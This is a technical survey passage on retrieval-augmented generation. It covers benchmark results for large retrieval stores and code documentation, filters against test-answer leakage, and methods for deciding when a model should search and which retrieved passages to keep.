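Lyu and colleagues suspected that retrieval had failed on reasoning tests partly because researchers were searching the wrong documents, often just Wikipedia. They built CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words from filtered web pages, textbooks, academic papers, mathematics sites, forums and code. A fast search of compressed vectors finds candidates, and a stronger encoder then ranks them using full vectors. The system needs 456 GB of memory, while an earlier web-scale store needed over 12 TB.

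The researchers gave each model the top ten passages. MMLU Pro has difficult exam questions with ten options, MATH has competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions written to be hard to answer by searching the web. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with retrieval.

| Model | MMLU Pro | MATH | GPQA physics | GPQA biology | GPQA chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
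| Mistral 7B | 32.6 → 42.8 | 13.4 → 16.3 | 27.8 → 33.7 | 44.9 → 38.5 | 22.4 → 25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (July 2024) | 39.8 → 53.1 | 46.9 → 55.9 | 26.7 → 29.4 | 47.4 → 47.4 | 25.7 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (April 2025) | 49.4 → 60.6 | 56.3 → 60.3 | 38.5 → 42.2 | 56.4 → 52.6 | 29.5 → 27.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | 57.8 → 65.4 | 72.3 → 77.0 | 64.2 → 62.0 | 78.2 → 73.1 | 50.8 → 45.4 |

On MMLU, an easier and broader exam, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 68.9% to 75.3%. The gains the paper highlights, such as 33% on MMLU Pro, are relative changes.

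The choice of documents mattered, as Lyu and colleagues expected. Llama 3.1 8B scored 52.7% on MATH with three passages from mathematics sites alone, but 46.1%, slightly below its closed-book score, with three from the copy of Wikipedia that most retrieval research uses. Document choice may also explain why the earlier study of small models found almost no gain on school arithmetic, since its searches returned worksheets and product listings.

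The large gains on MMLU Pro are weaker evidence about reasoning than they appear, because models answered those questions without writing out any steps. On MATH and GPQA, they reasoned first. If they had done the same on MMLU Pro, they might have worked out some of what the passages supplied.

The larger Llama model did worse with retrieval in all three GPQA subjects. Without retrieval, it was far better than the 8B model at physics and chemistry, so it had more right answers that retrieval could turn wrong. However, QwQ 32B, a reasoning model from late 2024, improved with retrieval from 58.1% to 63.1% on a subset of 198 GPQA questions and from 91.0% to 93.2% on 500 MATH problems. These gains amount to about ten questions each, so chance could explain much of them. In an earlier study, QwQ scored only 83.2% on the same 500 problems without retrieval, so the difference in test set-up affected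 its score more than retrieval did.

### Checking for leaked answers

These tests are public, so a web-scale store may contain the questions along with their solutions. Lyu and colleagues compared each paragraph $P$ with each test question $Q$ by listing every run of 13 consecutive words in both. They removed the paragraph if

$$\frac{|Q \cap P|}{|Q \cup P|} > 0.7$$

A filter that removes paragraphs whose 13-word runs largely overlap with a question's catches near-copies of the question, but it can miss the answer. A 50-word question has 38 such runs. A paragraph with that question and a 100-word solution has 138, so the overlap is only 28% and the filter keeps the paragraph. If the solution is in a separate paragraph, the filter removes the question and keeps the solution. It would also miss a reworded question.

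The comparison with Google Search used a stricter filter that removed any paragraph sharing a 13-word run with the question. It also blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many test sets. Web search raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU Pro score from 39.8% to 46.4% without this filter, but only to 42.8% with it, so more than half of the apparent gain came from the removed text. Some of that text may have been legitimately useful, but the result is a good reason to distrust any web search gain measured on a public test without such a filter.

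Filtering CompactDS itself had less effect. In tests on eight of its sources, filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU and MMLU Pro and raised them on MATH. Near-copies of the questions therefore don't explain retrieval's gain on MATH, but this filter was looser, so it is unclear how many solutions remained.

### Algorithms and interfaces

*CodeRAG-Bench* (Wang, Asai and colleagues, 2024) compared retrieved and ideal documents across several kinds of programming task. The next table shows the percentage of tasks for which the model's code passed the tests. The last row is for GPT-4o (2024), and the others are for GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024). The same search system, based on an OpenAI encoder, supplied the retrieved documents in every row.

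| Test | What the code has to do | No documents | Retrieved | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Solve a basic problem | 72.6 | 73.8 | – |
| LiveCodeBench | Solve a newer contest problem | 35.3 | 35.8 | – |
| DS-1000 | Use one of seven popular data libraries | 43.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 |
| ODEX | Use one of 79 libraries | 41.7 | 40.3 | 40.3 |
| ODEX-hard | Use one of the 20 rarest of these | 17.2 | 17.2 | 24.1 |
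| RepoEval | Write a function for an existing project | 23.9 | 48.0 | 39.1 |
| SWE-bench Lite | Fix a reported problem in a project | 2.3 | 21.0 | 30.7 |

The first two rows of the table cover general algorithm problems, where retrieval barely changed the results. The table leaves out the ideal document for HumanEval because that document was the solution itself. In a separate test, tutorials raised GPT-4o's HumanEval score from 75.6% to 90.2%, but Wang and colleagues noticed that many of the retrieved tutorials and forum posts discussed the same problem the model was asked to solve. Library documentation raised the score to 90.9%, but it rarely contains solutions to such exercises, so something else about the prompt may also have helped.

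For popular libraries, even the right documentation didn't help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, which had probably learned these libraries in training. The search was also poor at finding the right entries, and on DS-1000, GPT-3.5 scored almost seven points lower with the retrieved documents than without them.

Documentation should help most with rare libraries. The ODEX-hard scores are all multiples of 1/29, so the test apparently has only 29 problems, and GPT-3.5 solved two more of them with ideal documents. The pattern across models is better evidence, because ideal documents helped eight of the ten models tested and harmed none.

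On SWE-bench Lite, stronger models gained more from being given the files that needed editing. GPT-4o went from solving 2.3% of the problems to 30.7%, and GPT-3.5 from 0.7% to 6.3%, while the eight open models stayed below 1%. As with private documents, the models get almost nothing right without retrieval, so retrieval can't make their results much worse. The gain depends on whether the model can work out the fix once it has the code.

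### New and changed libraries

A model may be good at using a library but write code for the wrong version. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 problems that each require a particular version of a Python library. In one, GPT-4o mini had to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. It set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, which that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

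All the versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training, but they had difficulty distinguishing between them. Without documentation, the best models, including o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, solved 48–51% of the problems. Retrieving documentation raised success rates by up to 10%, but over 40% of the problems remained unsolved.

Running the code and returning the error message helped at least as much. With one such correction, GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 63.4% and GPT-4.1 mini from 44.2% to 68.0%. An error message is more useful than a general page because it concerns the line that failed and may even include the fix, as it did for the Seaborn chart. But this also makes the test easier than a real project where nobody has written messages this helpful.

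Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, studied 270 changes that eight Python libraries made after December 2023. They tested 11 models, mostly older open ones such as CodeLlama, along with GPT-4o mini. Given only a short note about a change, the models tried to follow it 74.6% of the time, and 42.6% of those attempts ran, so about 32% of all the programs both followed the note and ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share of attempts that ran to 66.4%, and asking the models to check their own code raised it by about 11 more points.

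Both conditions included information about the change, so these figures show the value of fuller documentation, not the full gain from retrieval. Ashik and colleagues cite another study in which retrieval raised success by up to 13.5% on Rust programming interfaces that the models had not seen.

Some of the failures come from conflicts with what the model learned in training, as when it answers a question with last year's passport fee. Among the programs that ignored the change, 16.4% used the old interface. Among those that followed it but did not run, the most common error was a wrong parameter, at 26.6%. Exact names and arguments matter so much that some systems keep little else from the documentation. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reduces official documentation to valid import lines and short usage examples before the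 model writes any code.

### Whole repositories

A repository is the full collection of files in a software project. Its functions and variables are often private or too obscure for a model to have learned, and outside documents can't replace them. On RepoEval, GPT-4o scored 32.4% without retrieval and 62.2% with code from the same repository. It scored lower than it did without retrieval when given library documentation (27.8%) or code from other repositories (28.2%).

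Some of the code needed for a programming task may share little wording with the task's description. A function that calculates a refund, for example, may depend on a class that stores customer accounts and a variable that sets the tax rate. *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026) reports that similarity-based searches often miss classes and variables, and that missing something the code depends on does far more harm than including some irrelevant code.

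Earlier studies summarized in *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) and *Specification Portability Across LLM Development Agents* (2026) found that irrelevant code can make the result worse. A model can sometimes ignore an extra file, but when the code it needs is missing, it can only guess at the names of variables it has never seen.

The best search method also depends on the task. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) tests how well search methods find the files a coding agent needs. Vector search led on most overall measures, but a map of the repository's structure was better for tracing an error to the code that caused it. Combining several rankings beat the best single method on three of the tasks.

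## Deciding when to retrieve and what to keep

A system that retrieves for every question rescues some answers and harms others. To measure how much choosing when to retrieve could help, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on 500 questions from TriviaQA. The model answered 63.6% correctly without retrieval and 61.0% with it. If it had retrieved only when its closed-book answer was wrong, it would have reached 73.6%. Retrieval therefore rescued 10.0% of all the questions and harmed 12.6%. The rescue rate was 27% of the questions the model got wrong without retrieval, and the harm rate was 20% of those it got right. At those rates, retrieval breaks even at a closed-book accuracy of about 58%, below the model's 63.6%.

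No real system can choose perfectly, because it can only estimate which of its answers are wrong, and that estimate depends on when it makes the choice.

| When the system decides | What it can use | What it has already spent |
|---|---|---|
| Before doing anything | The question's wording, type and topic | Almost nothing |
| After a closed-book draft | Also the draft and the model's confidence in it | One or more model answers |
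| After the search | The question, the passages and their search scores | One search |
| After drafting answers with and without retrieval | Everything above, plus the second answer | One search and two answers |

A decision made after the search can still prevent harm, but it can't save the cost of searching. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, write the general rule as

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid c, q] > \lambda\, C$$

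where $Y_1$ and $Y_0$ are the quality of the answer with and without retrieval, $q$ is the question, $c$ is the model's confidence and $C$ is the cost of retrieving. The developer chooses $\lambda$, which is zero if only quality matters.

### Predicting the gain

Dado and colleagues tested how well a system can predict the gain for each question. They used Falcon-3-10B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 3,600 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and five Wikipedia passages from either keyword or vector search. The predictors had to estimate the logarithmic gain

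$$\log \frac{Q_{\text{with}} + \epsilon}{Q_{\text{without}} + \epsilon}, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-12}$$

Here $Q$ is a score for how well an answer agrees in meaning with the reference answer. Three small models each produced a separate version of it. A rise in $Q$ from 0.4 to 0.6 is a gain of 0.41, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 is a loss of the same size. A rise from 0.1 to 0.3 is a gain of 1.10, so the same increase in $Q$ counts for more when the closed-book answer was poor.

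Most gains were close to zero, and the large ones were more often positive than negative. On the HotpotQA test set, retrieval worsened over 30% of the answers, but some of those losses may only reflect a small change in wording.

The next table gives the range of correlations between predicted and actual gain across both models, both searches, the three datasets and the three scores.

| What the predictor uses | Correlation |
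|---|---|
| Statistics about the question's words | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Scores and order of the search results | −0.06 to 0.31 |
| Text of the question and passages (trained) | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The model's internal state after reading them (trained) | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and closed-book answer (trained) | 0.36 to 0.69 |
| Question, passages and both answers (trained) | 0.45 to 0.89 |

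The predictors that used only the question mostly measured how rare its words were in the document collection. They failed, probably because the gain from retrieval depends on what the model can answer without it and what the search finds, and word rarity is a poor guide to either. Predictors that used the answers with and without retrieval did best, but they require the system to generate both.

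The internal probe estimates the gain from retrieval before the model writes anything, which avoids 82–95% of the computation that writing answers with and without passages would take. By that point, the model has already turned the prompt into a long list of numbers. Dado and colleagues added two small sets of trainable weights to the model, one for the question alone and one for the question with passages. Each set predicts the quality of the answer from those numbers, and comparing the two predictions gives the expected gain. In one test on TriviaQA, letting the model write the first eight tokens of each answer made the probe nearly as accurate as the predictor that read both answers in full.

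They then kept the answer with retrieval whenever the predicted gain was positive, and the answer without it otherwise. These are average scores out of 100 from a GPT-4o judge, for Falcon with keyword search.

| Strategy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always retrieve | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Follow the internal probe | 50.1 | 53.0 | 78.2 |
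| Choose perfectly | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

Compared with always retrieving, the probe added 2.4 points on Natural Questions and 1.8 on TriviaQA, about 30% of what perfect decisions about when to retrieve would have added. The half-point gain on HotpotQA was not statistically significant. With vector search, which found better passages, choosing when to retrieve usually helped less, and on some measures the probe added nothing.

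The scores sometimes conflicted on whether retrieval helped. For Llama with keyword search on Natural Questions, retrieval slightly raised the scores from two of the three small models but lowered the third's from 0.439 to 0.329. A predictor trained on one score may therefore learn to choose answers that are worse by another. Each predictor was also trained on 24,000 questions from the same dataset it was tested on, so its accuracy on a company's own questions is unknown. The probe also needs access to a model's internals, which commercial providers rarely give.

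In an earlier study, Tian and colleagues had less success predicting the gain from retrieval. They combined their relevance estimates with measures of how readable the passages were and how predictable their text was for the model. On Natural Questions, the best combination of measures available before the model answered had a correlation of only 0.24 with the gain. The correlation was 0.26 when they also used the model's confidence in its answer with retrieval. Predicting the quality of that answer was easier, with correlations of up to 0.40.

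The two studies used different scores and kinds of correlation, but their results probably differ mainly because their predictors had different inputs. The predictors in the earlier study used summary numbers instead of the text, and never used the closed-book answer, on which half of the gain depends. In one of that study's examples, the model correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar as the winner of the most MVP awards in the NBA, but no longer did so when given a relevant passage that said "he" had won six without naming him. A relevance score can't detect this problem, but comparing the answers with and without the passage might.

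### Question complexity

Adaptive retrieval systems decide for each question whether to search and how often. One such system, Adaptive-RAG, uses a small classifier to sort questions by difficulty. It then answers without searching, searches once, or searches repeatedly with reasoning in between.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared Adaptive-RAG with 34 other adaptive methods, all using Llama 3.1 8B. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, Adaptive-RAG scored 45.4%, against 37.4% for always searching once. But searching repeatedly for every question also scored 45.4%, so the improvement came from the repeated searches. Adaptive-RAG's classifier reduced the average number of searches from 4.4 to 2.6 without lowering the score.

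Marina and colleagues tried to decide whether to search by using facts about the question that a system can get without running the language model, such as how popular its topic is or whether it asks for a comparison. On TriviaQA, a rule based on the question's type gave 64.0% accuracy while the system searched for only 29% of the questions. Never searching gave two fewer correct answers out of 500. On the other five datasets, most of these rules led the system to search for nearly every question, and accuracy was close to that of always searching.

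### Model uncertainty

Another approach lets the model draft an answer and searches only if the model seems unsure. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Decide Then Retrieve*, measure uncertainty by the probability that the model gave to each of the $T$ tokens in its draft:

$$u = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

A value of 0.005 means the tokens had a typical probability of about 99.5%. Even with this strict threshold, Qwen2.5-72B skipped the search for a quarter of the questions in five datasets. The system's exact-match score was 40.5%, compared with 38.8% for always retrieving and 31.9% for never retrieving. It also searched differently, combining results for the question with results for a passage the model had written, so the trigger may account for only part of the gain.

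Chen and colleagues reason that retrieval is worthwhile when

$$P_{\text{ret}} \times P_{\text{gen}} > P_{\text{param}}$$

where $P_{\text{ret}}$ is the chance that the search finds the right passages, $P_{\text{gen}}$ is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and $P_{\text{param}}$ is the chance that it answers correctly without them. If the first two are 70% and 90%, the system should search whenever the model's own chance is below 63%. This assumes that a failed search always leads to a wrong answer. If the model still answered 30% of those questions correctly, retrieval would succeed 72% of the time and the threshold should be higher.

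Asking a small model whether it needed to search worked badly. Qwen2.5-7B triggered a search on only 0.1% of the questions and scored 22.9%, compared with 35.8% when it always retrieved. The 72-billion-parameter version triggered a search on 51.4% and scored 38.5%, almost the same as when it always retrieved.

More elaborate triggers don't reliably do better. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes FLARE, which checks each sentence as the model drafts it and searches if any token's probability falls below a threshold. In the tests by Moskvoretskii and colleagues, FLARE scored 45.0% on Natural Questions with about two searches per question, while always searching once scored 49.6%. A much simpler method, which asked the model for several answers and searched if they differed, scored 51.2% with 0.58 searches per question.

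A method can also give good answers without being good at deciding when to search. DRAGIN, a method related to FLARE, had the highest TriviaQA accuracy of the methods compared (66.6%), but its trigger was hardly better than chance at separating questions the model could answer alone from those it couldn't. Its advantage must have come from something else, perhaps the extra searches and reasoning.

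Token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, so Sah and colleagues prompted the models for a confidence score instead. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 3,000 questions, and the system searched when the score was below a threshold chosen for that model.

| Strategy | Average F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
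| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 5.0 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 4.0 | 1,540 |

The system retrieved a fifth fewer passages but used 28% more tokens, because it first had to prompt the model for a draft and a confidence level. Some of the apparent improvement can't come from better choices about when to retrieve. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, GPT-5.5's confidence level was never high enough to skip the search, so both strategies retrieved for every question, yet the confidence-based system scored 0.666 against 0.651. Differences in prompts or random variation between runs may explain this. For the individual models and datasets, only three of the 18 differences from constant retrieval were statistically significant, and constant retrieval scored higher in one of those three.

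### Trained self-assessment

Models can also learn to judge their own answers. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had Qwen3-4B answer a question and then say whether the answer was correct. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

Before extra training, nearly all the confidence values were close to 0 or 1, so changing the search threshold gave a developer little control over how often the model searched. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of TriviaQA questions with a search only from 25% to 31%. After training on examples of correct self-assessment, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%. The model gained 18.75 points when it searched for 58% of the questions, compared with 19.75 points when it searched for all of them.

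Xie and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, makes models overconfident. Their experiment supports their training method as a remedy better than it supports this claim about the cause. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 16.3 to 3.4 percentage points with their method, but it also fell slightly, to 13.5, with more reinforcement learning.

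### Learned search control

In agentic search, the model must decide after every result whether to search again. Training that rewards only the final answer gives little indication of which searches were useful. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a controller during training that scores each search by how new the information is and how much it helps with the answer. If several searches in a row score low, the controller prompts the model to stop. If the model tries to stop while searches are still useful and the right answer still looks unlikely, the controller prompts it to search once more.

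The model also starts with only the title and first sentence of each passage, then chooses which passages to open in full. The controller intervenes less often as training progresses, and the trained model works without it.

With Qwen2.5-7B, this method averaged 47.9% on seven datasets, 9.4 points more than Search-R1, an earlier agent trained from the same starting model. Search-R1 did better when trained from a different version of Qwen, which cut the lead to under five points. In tests with a smaller model, removing the gradual opening of passages lowered the score by 4.7 points, and removing the stop and continue messages lowered it by 3.1. How much text the model reads therefore seems to matter at least as much as how often it searches. None of these datasets tests abstention, where the remedies for over-searching matter most.

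### When a model is confident and wrong

Uncertainty triggers work only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. They do on average, but with many exceptions. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, GPT-5.5's average stated confidence was 85%, but 36% of its answers exactly matched the reference. Exact matching exaggerates this gap but is unlikely to account for all of it. When retrieval improved the answer to one of two questions but not the other, choosing between them by the models' confidence picked the one that improved about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

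Models sometimes give a wrong answer with high certainty even though they have learned the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reported this pattern, and *HACK* (2025) measured how common it is. Across several models and certainty measures, 9–43% of the wrong answers that models gave despite having learned the right one came with high certainty. A system that retrieves only when confidence is low would not search in any of these cases.

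Outdated knowledge causes a similar problem. If the old passport fee of 80 appeared on many training pages, a model may have high confidence in that figure and skip the search it needs. Searching for every question about prices would work better here than using confidence to decide.

Confidence is no more reliable after retrieval. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives an example in which a model was asked which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The reference answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby. The model answered Ramesses II all five times it was asked because it had the same misleading evidence each time.

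Julka found that five answers to the same question all agreed in 59% of the errors with vector search and in 42% of those with a search through a network of linked facts. Checking whether the passages supported the answer exposed many of these errors. Accepting only answers that passed checks on the answers, the passages and the search itself raised accuracy from 69.7% to 91.9%, but only 7.7% of the answers passed.

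This also makes it risky to draft answers with and without retrieval and keep the more confident one. *LODESTAR* (2026) points out that retrieved text tends to make a model more certain, so this rule favors answers based on misleading passages. False hints similarly made the translation model surer of its wording. In the gain-prediction study, the change in certainty predicted Falcon's gain moderately well. For Llama, on one of the three scores, it was almost uncorrelated with the gain on two of the three datasets.

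### Filtering the passages

Even when the model should search, it needn't read everything the search returns. A filter can remove the passages that seem useless. The filter in *ReAG* (2025), a system for questions about images, is a model trained to predict whether a passage is relevant. It keeps a passage only if the probability of "yes" is above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes more distracting passages, but also more of the needed ones.

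Suppose that a search returns every passage needed for a question, along with six distracting ones. Each distracting passage that reaches the model has a 5% chance of spoiling the answer, and the model knows none of the facts itself. A lenient filter keeps 95% of the needed passages and 50% of the distracting ones. A strict filter keeps 70% and 10%. If these chances are independent, the probability of a complete and correct answer with $n$ needed passages is

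$$k^n\,(1 - 0.05\,d)^6$$

where $k$ is the share of needed passages that the filter keeps and $d$ is the share of distracting ones.

| Filter | One passage needed (the passport fee) | Four passages needed (everything for a renewal) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 74% |
| Lenient | 82% | 70% |
| Strict | 68% | 23% |

The lenient filter helps with the single fact but slightly harms the longer answer, because the filter has four chances to remove something that answer needs. The strict filter harms both, but it harms the longer answer far more. The loss would be smaller for a model that can already produce some of the facts without retrieval, or for a system that answers without passages when the filter rejects them all, as Kim and colleagues' medical system does.

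*FAIR-RAG* (2025) describes a system that prompts its filter to keep a document when in doubt and to remove only documents about a completely different person or topic. For a question about Terry Richardson's age, it would keep a page about him that lacks his birth date but remove one about Tony Richardson. This preserves partial evidence, but it also keeps on-topic passages that lack the answer, and distracting passages are often of this kind.

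A cautious filter may also have little left to remove. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026) reports a test on LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories. The filter used a keyword-score cutoff low enough to protect the helpful passages. It left almost every prompt unchanged, because nearly all the passages below the cutoff had already been left out for lack of space. A stricter limit removed about a quarter of the input tokens and left the number of correct answers similar, but more aggressive settings generally reduced that number.
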